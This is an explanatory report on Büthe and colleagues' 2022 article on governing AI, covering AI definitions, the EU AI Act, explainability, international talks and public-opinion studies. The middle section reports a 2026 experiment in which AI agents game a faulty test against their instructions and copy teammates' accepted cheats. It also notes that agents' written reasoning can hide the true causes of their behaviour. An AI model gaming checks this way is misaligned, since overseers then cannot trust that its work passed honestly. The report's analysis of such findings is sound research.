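# "Governing AI – attempting to herd cats?" by Tim Büthe and co-authors (2022)

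## What is the article, and what does it mean by AI and governance?

*Governing AI* (2022), by Tim Büthe, Christian Djeffal and colleagues, is a scholarly article on how societies make rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and how they might make better ones. It is the 32-page introduction to a special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy*, where five research articles follow it. The full title, "Governing AI – attempting to herd cats?", hints at the main argument, that AI systems are hard to steer with rules because they learn and adapt by themselves. The article defines terms, connects the five studies to a wider literature and sketches an agenda for research and policy, but it presents no data of its own.

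### Authors, origin and date

The five authors come from several disciplines. Büthe, the corresponding author, holds the chair for international relations at the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy, part of the Technical University of Munich. Djeffal is a professor of law, science and technology at the same university. Christoph Lütge holds the university's chair in business ethics and is founding director of its Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. Sabine Maasen works in science studies, the field that examines how science and society shape each other, and moved from Munich to the University of Hamburg during the project. Nora von Ingersleben-Seip was writing a doctorate at Büthe's chair. Büthe had earlier written *The New Global Rulers* (2011) with Walter Mattli, about the private bodies that set standards for the world economy.

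The special issue grew out of a workshop held from 10 to 12 February 2020 at Raitenhaslach, a conference centre of the Munich university. Büthe and von Ingersleben-Seip organised it with Zlatina Georgieva and the economist Hanna Hottenrott. The workshop's title referred to new technologies, market competition and public policy, but not to AI. Some of the agenda at the end of the introduction was developed elsewhere, including in an EU-funded project on global governance and a transatlantic dialogue on AI led by two think tanks, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies.

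The introduction appeared online on 4 November 2022, shortly before OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November. By January 2023, an estimated 100 million people a month were using ChatGPT, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was still a proposal when the introduction appeared. The European Commission had put it forward in April 2021, the European Parliament passed the final text in March 2024, and the EU published it that July.

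The article's publication date, 2022, matters for the rest of this report. Büthe and colleagues mention chatbots only once, in a list. Most of their examples are systems built for one job, such as estimating credit risk, examining X-rays or warning lorry drivers of a cyclist in the blind spot.

### What counts as governance

Governance covers all the ways rules steer behaviour, whoever makes them. These rules include laws, technical standards, ethics codes and a company's internal policies. Büthe and colleagues don't formally define the word, but they use it to include proposals from governments, companies, civil society groups and academics, ranging from loose norms to binding regulations. Both a carmaker's code of conduct for its driving software and an act of parliament would count. In an earlier chapter on AI in public administration, Djeffal (2020) went further, naming law, technology,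 organisation, strategy and visions as ways to influence and govern AI. That list would include a government's published picture of the future as well as its statutes.

A concept this broad makes counting difficult. The introduction cites 1,459 AI policy measures that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had recorded among its members. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites more than 700 national initiatives from 60 countries and territories, also crediting the OECD's database in 2021. The two figures presumably cover different things (the larger one includes funding programmes), and neither is much use without knowing what it includes.

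The wide concept is useful in one respect, because it includes governance beyond national law. Tallberg and colleagues also report an inventory by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, which lists 166 AI governance initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021 and 154 by national authorities. Looking only at national law would miss more than half of that total, even before counting companies or charities.

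### The definition of AI, clause by clause

John McCarthy and three co-authors coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 grant application. They did not really define it, but conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Büthe and colleagues see some advantage in this looseness, because the same label could cover quite different techniques as the field moved from linear methods to Bayesian ones, which update probabilities as evidence comes in, and then to machine learning, in which a system improves from data. But the looseness also creates uncertainty about which rules apply to what, and leads to lawsuits to settle the question. It causes problems for scholars too, and here Büthe and colleagues borrow the political scientist Giovanni Sartori's worry about "concept stretching", in which a term becomes less informative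 about each case as it covers more of them.

Büthe and his co-authors offer a five-part working definition for the special issue, and they asked contributors who departed from it to do so explicitly.

An AI system has some means of gathering inputs from its environment, such as a camera, a microphone, or presumably an online form.

It then processes those inputs and relates them "algorithmically to previously stored data". An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and the stored data might be records of a million past loans or a collection of labelled X-rays.

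By this definition, AI carries out tasks with some degree of autonomy, meaning "without simultaneous, ongoing human intervention". This is a modest standard, since a system can meet it without choosing its own aims. Elsewhere in the introduction, Büthe and colleagues insist that AI cannot determine on its own what it should optimise.

AI can learn, which allows it to support, imitate or even improve on human decisions. According to a note in the article, feedback makes the system better at reaching a specified objective, and this feedback may be under human control ("supervised") or fully automatic ("unsupervised"). Computer scientists normally use these terms instead to describe whether the training examples include the right answers.

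Finally, AI does all this only for "well-specified, albeit possibly quite complex tasks", not for tasks in general as a person does. Büthe and colleagues say this limit holds "at least at this point of technological development".

Much of this is close to the definition that the EU's expert group on AI published in 2019. That definition, as Tallberg and colleagues quote it, covers systems that analyse their environment and take actions, "with some degree of autonomy", to achieve specific goals. Critics called it both too broad and too narrow. The introduction's definition differs mainly by including learning, which the expert group's leaves out. A traditional expert system, which follows a decision tree written by hand, could therefore meet the 2019 definition but would struggle to meet the introduction's.

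### Three test cases

How well does the definition sort actual machines?

An ordinary thermostat senses the temperature, compares it with a stored setting and switches the boiler on while everyone is asleep. If one number counts as stored data, the thermostat has inputs, processing and a little autonomy, but the article's definition of AI excludes it because it does not learn. A "smart" thermostat that learns when a household gets up in the morning is much harder to exclude. It performs a single task, and the definition refers to "a wide variety of tasks", but that phrase makes better sense as a description of AI systems taken together, since Büthe and colleagues plainly regard a program that only reads X-rays as AI. The smart thermostat therefore meets the definition, though whether anyone needs to govern it is a separate question.

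The definition does not settle whether a model that learned only while it was being built has a "capacity for learning". The introduction uses the estimation of default risk as an example of AI, and a credit-scoring model does this by relating an applicant's details to the repayment records of earlier borrowers and producing a score without human intervention. But a bank might fit the model once and then freeze it, so that it learns nothing in use. The note about feedback fits either reading of the definition. The comparison with cats fits a frozen model badly, because it suggests systems that keep changing after their makers release them. The ambiguity matters because many models used to make decisions about people could be frozen in this way.

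The hardest case is a current AI agent, a program built around a large language model that breaks a request into steps, operates other software and may work for hours unattended. It takes inputs, processes them and acts with far more autonomy than anything the introduction describes. Whether it learns is less clear, since the underlying model usually stays fixed while the agent works, although the agent can keep notes and correct itself. It clearly doesn't fit the restriction to well-specified tasks, because people give agents vague jobs and leave them to work out the specifics.

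Gstrein and colleagues describe the change in technology behind this. Older machine-learning models needed new labelled examples for each new task, and could be brittle even within one task. For example, a model that detected brain tumours well on one medical centre's scans did markedly worse on another's. Foundation models are less tied to a single task, because developers train them on enormous amounts of data and then adapt them to many uses. The "well-specified tasks" clause is therefore best read as an accurate description of AI at the time. As a limit on what counts as AI, it would exclude the most capable systems now in use, and the hedge suggests that Büthe and colleagues did not mean it that way.

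### Why the wording matters in law

A vague definition of AI matters more in law than in scholarship, because in law the definition decides who has rights. The AI Act attaches duties and protections to "AI systems", so neither applies to software outside that term, whatever it does to people. Büthe and colleagues noted in 2022 that committees of the European Parliament held different, sometimes widely different, views of what AI was. According to Tallberg and colleagues, governments negotiating over lethal autonomous weapons under a United Nations arms convention had produced only a preliminary working definition of those weapons.

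The introduction's best illustration is in its first endnote. Representatives of German works councils, which employees elect to speak for them within a firm, told Büthe that employer associations were trying to narrow the draft Act's definition of AI. Under the narrower definition, employers' transparency duties and employees' participation rights would apply only to a product's machine-learning components, not to its other algorithms or the rest of the software containing those components.

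A hiring tool might use an ordinary filter to discard everyone with a two-year gap in their career, then use a learned model to rank the remaining applicants. Under the narrow definition, the firm would have to explain the ranking but would not have to mention the filter, even if the filter accounted for most of the rejections.

The evidence for the lobbying itself is weak. It comes from not-for-attribution conversations and emails in Munich in August and September 2022, and the informants were on the opposing side from the employers. The motive is believable, and the note shows that people in the workplace were already treating the definition as worth fighting over. But it does not establish how hard the employers lobbied or whether anyone in Brussels listened.

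The definition that the EU enacted in Article 3(1) of the Act gave neither side everything it wanted. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The term applies to a system, and the wording does not limit it to the machine-learning parts. But the final text dropped the 2021 proposal's long list of techniques, which had included ordinary statistical methods. An explanatory recital also excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, such as our ordinary thermostat. The hiring filter would be excluded too if a firm sold it separately, but it has a good claim to be covered as part of a tool that also contains a learned ranking.

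The Act's definition differs from the introduction's most on learning. It requires inference but makes later learning optional, since a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A credit model that no longer learns can therefore qualify. This is the better choice for a legislator, because a rejected applicant has the same grievance whether or not the model is still changing.

The Act also has a category that the introduction lacks, the general-purpose AI model. Gstrein and colleagues quote its definition as a model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition, which lawmakers settled on less than two years later, is nearly the reverse of the introduction's last clause.

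### Rules as "creative mirrors"

Büthe and colleagues argue that laws and other measures on AI mostly reflect how political actors perceive the technology, given their existing leanings, rather than objective truths about it. In their view, these actors also help to construct the technology by deciding what the problem is. The introduction calls such measures "creative mirrors" (*schaffende Spiegel*), a phrase from the historian Friedrich Meinecke, who drew on a metaphor of Goethe's.

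There are two claims here, and they need different evidence. One is that people see AI through their own concerns and write rules to match. The introduction supports this only with the different ways the special issue's contributors frame AI, which illustrates the claim but hardly tests it. Better evidence came later, from Germany. For *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem*, Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024) collected 6,421 statements about AI by parties, interest groups, scientific experts and public officials, from parliamentary debates, government consultations and quality newspapers. They mapped which policy issues each actor connected with AI.

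Most actors treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation policy and paid less attention to civil rights. Within that broad agreement, the issues they raised varied with their position. The governing parties stressed the issues in the government's AI strategy, the opposition raised quite different ones, and ministries made little effort to look beyond their own fields. This is roughly what the mirror claim predicts. However, this evidence covers only what actors say, and it remains to be shown that what a ministry says about AI carries over into statutes.

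The other claim, that rules construct the technology, is less precise. In a weak sense, it is surely right. If a law covers only the learned part of a hiring tool, every lawyer and compliance officer will treat that part as "the AI", and firms will have a reason to move awkward decisions into the rest of the tool. The Act's history is evidence against the stronger sense, that the nature of the technology matters little to the rules. Gstrein and colleagues report that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, who were already working on the Commission's proposal, and set off a debate about whether general-purpose AI needed its own laws. The final Act has such rules. Lawmakers changed their view of AI in response to the technology, which limited where they could draw the lines but still left them choices. Parliament's 2023 draft defined foundation models separately, and the final text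 included them in the general-purpose category.

### Reception

The cover sheet of an early, undated copy of the article lists 1,293 views and two citing articles. The article had only just come out, so these counts don't measure its later influence.

Two later works by researchers who did not contribute to the special issue cite the introduction. Lemke and colleagues cite it in passing, together with one of the special issue's research articles, to support the point that comprehensive AI regulation may be difficult because different countries' path dependencies will shape their rules. (Path dependence means that early choices narrow later ones.) This is a slightly free reading, because the introduction discusses path dependence as a problem of timing. Technology and rules should develop together, step by step, but the technology may become locked in before rule-makers can respond. The passage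 does not mention national differences.

The other work is *AI policymaking as drama* (2024), a critical essay by Powell and McKelvey that lists the introduction among its references. They draw on their own experience of taking part in government consultations about AI in the United Kingdom and Canada, and ask what critical scholars can achieve in them when hype and a sense of inevitability already dominate the discussion.

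## Why do the authors think AI is so hard to govern?

Büthe and colleagues begin with three features that they think set AI apart and explain why it needs governing. They draw these features from the special issue's opening article, by Mark Nitzberg and John Zysman.

### Three features of AI

AI depends on very large amounts of data and generally gives better results with more of it. Governing AI therefore involves deciding who can use which data, and the right answer depends on the purpose. Detailed medical histories and even genetic information could help researchers find treatments for rare diseases, so opening them up may be in the public interest. When a lender uses AI to estimate whether an applicant will default, people may want to withhold basic facts such as age, sex or neighbourhood, because using them could perpetuate old inequities or create new bias. A single rule for all data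 would restrict medical research too much or lenders too little. Withholding a fact may also not be enough, since a model can sometimes infer it from other details, such as someone's neighbourhood from where they shop.

AI also learns with some autonomy. It is good at finding locally optimal solutions (the best among nearby alternatives), even in problems with many variables, but it cannot decide what to optimise. A lender's model can find the pattern that best predicts default, but someone has to decide whether the bank wants the fewest defaults, the highest profit or more loans to first-time borrowers. Büthe and colleagues argue that handing such a choice to AI is itself a moral decision, and a more fundamental one, which people should not want machines to make for them. They are responding to the argument that a machine might detect human priorities better than most people can, if people's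 choices reveal their preferences and only consequences matter morally.

Finally, AI is mostly used as part of something else. The introduction's examples include robotic exoskeletons, chatbots and content moderation on social media. An exoskeleton raises questions of physical safety and a moderation system raises questions of free speech, even if they use similar learning techniques. General rules therefore suit some issues, while others need rules specific to one application.

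The argument that governing AI is like herding cats depends on autonomous learning, which is the truly new feature of AI. Dependence on data and combination with other products are less distinctive. Insurers pooled customer data long before AI, and electric motors were built into all sorts of machines.

### The herding-cats argument

Büthe and colleagues start from the democratic ideal that everyone a technology affects should have a chance to shape it, including people who would miss out if it never arrived. This is hard to achieve for any technology that changes quickly. They cite a 2022 German study by Busse and Baeva, in which most citizens felt they did not understand well enough how AI systems work. They also cite research suggesting that keeping the public involved in complex, fast-changing issues is difficult, even with some funding.

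They add that AI is more than a moving target because it is "fundamentally geared toward learning and adapting, on its own", and increasingly does so faster than people can. They therefore compare governing AI to herding cats, since it means trying to regulate something with a mind of its own. They say this conclusion depends on autonomous learning being a defining characteristic of AI, and concede that such learning was "still quite limited" in 2022.

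The comparison to herding cats conflates two difficulties. Cats are hard to herd because each wants to go its own way, whereas learning only means that a system's behaviour changes, and it can change constantly while still pursuing exactly the objective its maker gave it. Büthe and colleagues themselves say that AI cannot choose what to optimise. Their argument works as a claim about speed and unpredictability, even if machines have no will of their own.

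### Does AI really adapt on its own?

Many systems, like the bank's frozen credit model, do not learn in use. Their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) change only when the company releases a new version. Governments know how to regulate companies, so they could treat each version as a new product and require tests before its release, as they do for medicines.

However, a model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, all running on released models with fixed weights. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test would reject correct code. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. Agents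 using one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat listed there as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of 172 agents, 59 cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled "rejected". A regulator who had tested this model by itself would have learned little about how it behaves in a team.

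It is less clear how much independence this shows. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The habit faded when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and the gap shrank to 39% against 32%.

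One sentence in the instructions also caused much of the cheating. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. People who run a team of agents can rewrite its instructions or have honest agents post warnings. The warnings reduced cheating, though most agents still cheated if the record already contained an accepted cheat. So AI agents do adapt between releases, but the people who run them have a good deal of influence over how they adapt, and rules can apply to those people.

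AI that helps to build its successors is a stronger reply to the objection, because it bears directly on speed. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, internal data and access to staff. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the reason and thought that much of the speed-up came from AI itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wide range for the estimate, roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate may also hold only for well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and not for messier work.

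In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that doubling overall progress takes much more than double the research labour. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report.) Progress comes from both better ideas and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, ideas must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding ideas takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Finding ideas two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour, and perhaps ten times by now, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and people can misjudge their own productivity.

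If these figures are roughly right, rule-makers have less time than they did in 2022. But people at Anthropic still decide what to train and when to release it. Chan and Huamani report that METR understood AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. The assessment therefore supports the argument about moving targets more than the one about minds of their own.

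The comparison with cats leaves out the difficulty of getting evidence from developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. A government that cannot demand such evidence may not know how fast AI is advancing.

### Was it too early to worry about general AI?

According to Büthe and colleagues' summary, Nitzberg and Zysman thought AI fell short of human intelligence because it could not put information in context as people do, or construct its own narratives and worldview. They therefore considered it premature to worry about governing artificial general intelligence, meaning systems whose cognitive abilities fully match or exceed those of humans. Specific uses of AI might still need rules.

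This was a reasonable description of AI in 2022, but poor advice about timing. In the same special issue, Nitzberg and Zysman warn that path dependence leaves only a narrow window for governing a technology. If they are right, lawmakers should start thinking about general AI before it exists. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in one year, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to publication.

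The evidence from 2026 doesn't show when general AI will arrive. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she calls this a naive extrapolation. Even a modest chance of it would justify preparation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The worry was clearly not premature by then, and it probably wasn't in 2022 either, given how long laws take to make.

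### Can explanations make AI governable?

Even if nobody can be sure what an AI system will do next, people might insist on understanding it. Büthe and colleagues complain that writers on AI often treat "explainable AI" as a cure-all, when the phrase covers three different demands.

In the mildest case, research suggests that someone can reconstruct afterwards how a system reached its decision, but this takes so much effort and money that people rarely do it. Büthe and colleagues compare it to a stress test that a company runs on a small sample for quality control. Such a test would do little to help a rejected loan applicant whose case was not in the sample.

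By 2026 researchers could do some of this work by looking inside a model, with modest results. Vaid tested whether agents took a teammate's accepted cheat as permission, using a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. He trained a probe, a tool that detects a particular pattern in a model's internal activity, to recognize a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. This fits the permission theory, but the margins of error overlap, and a probe can only detect patterns the researcher thought to look for.

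In their written reasoning, the agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying. Vaid gives this less weight because such reasoning can omit the actual causes of a model's behaviour. Better evidence came from changing the label on an identical cheat and counting how many agents copied it.

A stricter demand is to understand an algorithm well enough to predict its decisions, an idea Büthe and colleagues call misleading. Many algorithms search for solutions in ways that can produce different results on different runs, and a system that keeps taking in new information may change its answer after a tiny change in the data. Vaid's single sentence about acceptance, which raised the number of cheats from 4 to 30, is a good example of that sensitivity.

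But people can often predict how a system behaves on average even when they cannot predict a single decision. Someone who repeated that experiment could roughly estimate how many agents would cheat, though not which ones. A regulator who has to approve a credit model mostly needs to know how often it is wrong and about whom, which testing can show. The objection is weaker still for a scoring model that is no longer being updated, because it will normally give the same applicant the same score every time.

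The strictest demand is that a person follow the system's reasoning in real time and approve a recommendation only after understanding every step. This goes well beyond a doctor checking an AI diagnosis against her own judgement. Computers now process data much faster than people can, so Büthe and colleagues object that slowing AI down in every case "defeats the purpose of using AI". They have a point, because a lorry's blind-spot system would act too late to protect a cyclist if someone had to review its reasoning first.

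Many decisions, though, can wait while someone goes through the reasoning. When a judge is deciding on bail, an hour's delay does little harm compared with a wrongful detention. Büthe and colleagues allow for this elsewhere by suggesting binding laws for critical decisions and ethics codes for less critical ones. Governments may accept some delay in war too. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that the United States and China agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But involvement is a much lower standard than understanding every step, and an officer who approves a strike in seconds may add very little to the decision.

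Delaying a decision is only useful if the reviewer can learn something in that time. A large language model's written reasoning may leave out the real causes of its output, so an hour spent reading it might not be enough. Demanding real-time review of decisions such as bail may therefore mean demanding simpler models, or no models at all.

Büthe and colleagues doubt that AI needs explanations this demanding to be legitimate. Most people don't know how their tap water gets clean, but they leave the details to experts as long as someone is accountable when evidence of a problem appears. People may come to see AI the same way, although the authors call for much more research on when such delegation is acceptable and works well.

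The analogy works better for accountability than for expertise. Water engineers understand their filters, and laboratories can test water against agreed limits, whereas even the developers of a large model cannot explain much of what it does. Contaminated water also tends to affect a whole district, so people will notice, but someone who loses a loan because of a model's mistake may never find out about the mistake.

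### Code crosses borders more easily than rules do

A country that solved these problems at home would still have to deal with AI from abroad. Code moves easily between countries, like other digital goods, and Büthe and colleagues expect useful applications to spread quickly unless political barriers prevent it. Data is easier to confine, and if a government keeps its country's data at home or censors it, the same algorithm may give different answers there than elsewhere.

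Technical experts from rival states, including the United States and China, work together on AI standards in transnational bodies, but their governments cooperate much less, particularly on ethics. In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted what the agency called the first global agreement on AI ethics, but the United States did not sign up. Büthe and colleagues found it hard to imagine meaningful agreements "beyond relatively small subsets of countries", and suggested that broad cooperation might require a grave crisis. They also thought the digital world might split into two or three blocs, perhaps with shared technical infrastructure but very different applications and content.

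The US-China talks of autumn 2026 were friendlier than this would suggest, but had little substance. In September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". They reached an understanding on military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it will work.

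The rivalry continued. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, AsiaOne reports. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A deal between the two countries hardly contradicts the article anyway, because two is the smallest possible subset.

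The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, are a better test of global agreement. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but others, including the United States, Russia and Israel, were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) explains that the 128 states in the relevant arms convention could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They instead promised to develop new rules within two years, and left open whether these would be binding.

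Büthe and colleagues would have predicted this outcome, but for a somewhat different reason. They blame the wide differences between countries' goals for AI, whereas in Geneva a large majority wanted much the same thing and a few states blocked it under the convention's consensus rule. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a second-hand account of a report in the *Guardian*, adds that the convention has produced no new law on weapons for 30 years, so AI can hardly be the whole problem. The willing countries could write their own treaty, as others did for landmines in 1997. But the big arms producers that opposed binding rules in Geneva would probably stay out, which would limit the treaty's effect just as the American absence limited UNESCO's agreement.

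## What did the five studies in the special issue find?

The five articles after the introduction cover technology companies, public opinion, government strategies, private ethical standards and self-driving cars. They differ so much in subject and method that Büthe and colleagues decline to draw firm conclusions from them as a group. The introduction's summaries are mostly fair, but they overstate some findings of the articles on public opinion and government strategies.

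### Platform firms as rule-makers

Nitzberg and Zysman (2022), in *Algorithms, data, and platforms*, ask how countries should govern AI at home and how they can live with each other's rules. They make an argument but do not test it empirically. They compare AI to steam power and electricity, and say that governments cannot govern it separately from the data, computing power and software it depends on. The most important companies here are the dominant platform firms, such as Google and Amazon, which huge numbers of people use to search, shop and communicate. Unless governments regulate these firms specifically, the firms' practices become the de facto rules for using data and algorithms.

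Zysman and Nitzberg explain why in a 2020 paper for the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. Platforms gather the large pools of data that AI needs, and AI in turn gives the platforms' owners more power. Regulating AI alone would therefore be like writing rules for steam engines and ignoring factories. One of their examples is YouTube, whose recommendation system aims to keep people watching. It may offer videos about ultramarathons to someone who watches videos about jogging, and extremist rants to someone who watches political rallies. YouTube chose that narrow aim, and because the platform is so large, the choice could change how people think.

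Platform firms sometimes shape the law. The 2022 article mentions Proposition 22, a ballot measure that Californians approved in November 2020. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash created and backed the measure, which let them keep paying their workers as independent contractors.

It is plausible that companies make rules by default, but less clear why platform firms should come first. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on its chips, which was at one point virtually indispensable for training advanced models. Nvidia is not a platform firm in Nitzberg and Zysman's sense. OpenAI and Anthropic became important by building models, without first owning a search engine or an online shop. A law aimed at the dominant platforms of 2022 could have missed all three companies.

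Nitzberg and Zysman recommend interoperability between countries instead of a single set of rules. Two countries might keep different privacy laws, for example, but agree on what a company from one must do to serve customers in the other. They thought even such limited agreements had become harder to reach since Russia invaded Ukraine. The journal's summary of their article presents interoperability as the main conclusion, but the introduction omits it and stresses the regulation of platforms.

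The introduction also makes the two authors sound more dismissive of general AI than they were, because it reports only that they found it premature to worry about governing it. In a note, they say that their focus on narrow AI "does not dismiss the eventual development" of general AI. In another note, they describe GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, as a key example of a new kind of system that learns from text without human labels.

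### Which algorithms would people prohibit?

If companies make rules by default, it matters whether the public would choose different ones. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, asks whether people want to restrict AI because it threatens their jobs or because it offends their values. These motives are hard to separate in an ordinary survey, because a system that puts people out of work may also discriminate against them.

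Ehret used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two options whose features vary at random. In a pair based on an example in the article, algorithm A makes a workplace more productive, so the firm hires more people, but it reports each worker's activity to outsiders without consent. Algorithm B asks for consent first, but the firm uses the productivity gains to replace workers. The respondent must say which algorithm the government should prohibit.

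A single answer reveals little, since A and B differ in several ways. But Ehret varied seven features at random: the risk of unemployment, job creation, privacy, how easily people can understand the algorithm, discrimination, the field of use, and whether the algorithm makes choices between humans and things. Over many pairs, algorithms with a high unemployment risk are on average like the others in every other respect. If people prohibited 57% of those algorithms and 42% of the ones with no such risk, the risk itself would account for the 15-point difference. (The two percentages are made up, but 15 points is the effect Ehret found in Germany.)

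In 2019, 932 people in five countries each judged five pairs. The table gives the change in the probability of prohibition, in percentage points, for four of the features.

| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | UK | China | Chile | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High unemployment risk | +15 | +11 | +7 | +11 | +7 |
| Job creation | −13 | −14 | −13 | −9 | −7 |
| Data collection without consent | +22 | +14 | +9 | none detected | +8 |
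| Discrimination | +17 | +10 | none detected | +9 | none detected |

India's unemployment figure refers to a "somewhat high" risk. The evidence is weaker for two of the effects, privacy in China and job creation in India.

People in all five countries cared about jobs to a fairly similar degree. They gave algorithms credit for creating jobs for society at large, even though people like themselves would become unemployed. Their reactions to ethical problems varied much more between countries.

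Büthe and colleagues write that Indians and Chinese respond to privacy violations "almost as strongly as UK citizens", but the effects in India and China are 8 and 9 points, roughly three-fifths of the 14 points in the UK. Ehret also says that the UK and Germany are ahead of China, India and Chile on this point. The introduction is right that Indians and Chinese care about privacy, and it is right about Chile, where Ehret found no effect.

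The introduction also says that ethical concerns outweigh economic ones only in Germany and the UK. This is hard to see in the separate effects for the UK, where job creation matters as much as privacy, and unemployment about as much as discrimination. The pattern is clearer when Ehret combines features in an algorithm that shares private data without consent, discriminates, weighs people against money and is impossible to understand. Germans, and less certainly Britons, were more likely than average to prohibit it even if it created jobs and put few people out of work. But this combination has four ethical faults and only two economic benefits, so the result partly reflects how many features of each kind Ehret included.

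The sample limits all of these comparisons. It averages fewer than 190 people per country, all of whom had signed up to online panels. Büthe and colleagues acknowledge this in a note, but think the countries are still comparable because the samples are unrepresentative in similar ways, with too many young and highly educated people. That is doubtful, because the average respondent was about 28 in India and 47 in Chile, and women made up 30% of the Indian sample but about half of the British, German and Chilean ones. Ehret has no demographic data for China. He also recruited respondents in different ways, using a university's panels in Britain, Chile and India, and commercial platforms for online work in Germany and China.

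The experiment also made people prohibit one algorithm in every pair, so their choices show which algorithm they disliked more, but not whether they wanted to ban either one.

### A larger survey after ChatGPT

In a newer experiment with a much bigger sample, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked directly about rules. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

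On average, respondents in every country agreed that AI needs regulation, with support ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China on a scale from 1 to 7. They chose about 56% of the safety proposals they saw and 44% of the innovation proposals. This gap of 12 percentage points shows a clear but moderate preference for safety. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

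Countries differed most on who should make the rules. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the United States preferred governments, while Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. Chinese respondents favoured national rules, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and respondents in the other five countries favoured international ones. Overall, respondents were indifferent between governments and firms for AI at work, and leaned more strongly towards international rules for AI in war.

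This supports part of what Ehret found. Britons and Germans were again among the most cautious. The preference for safety was weakest in India and China, where it fell just short of statistical significance. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary the effects on jobs, so they cannot show whether ethical or economic worries matter more. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety, whereas left-right ideology made no difference.

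The samples are much better than Ehret's, with quotas for age, gender and education, though they also come from online panels. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check that required ticking only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. The results are slightly stronger among those who passed.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which stresses innovation and leaves much to the market, doesn't match what Americans want. They are probably right about the direction, but the proposals don't include any downsides of safety, such as more expensive products or slower medical progress, and people might choose differently if they had to accept them.

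### What governments say they will do

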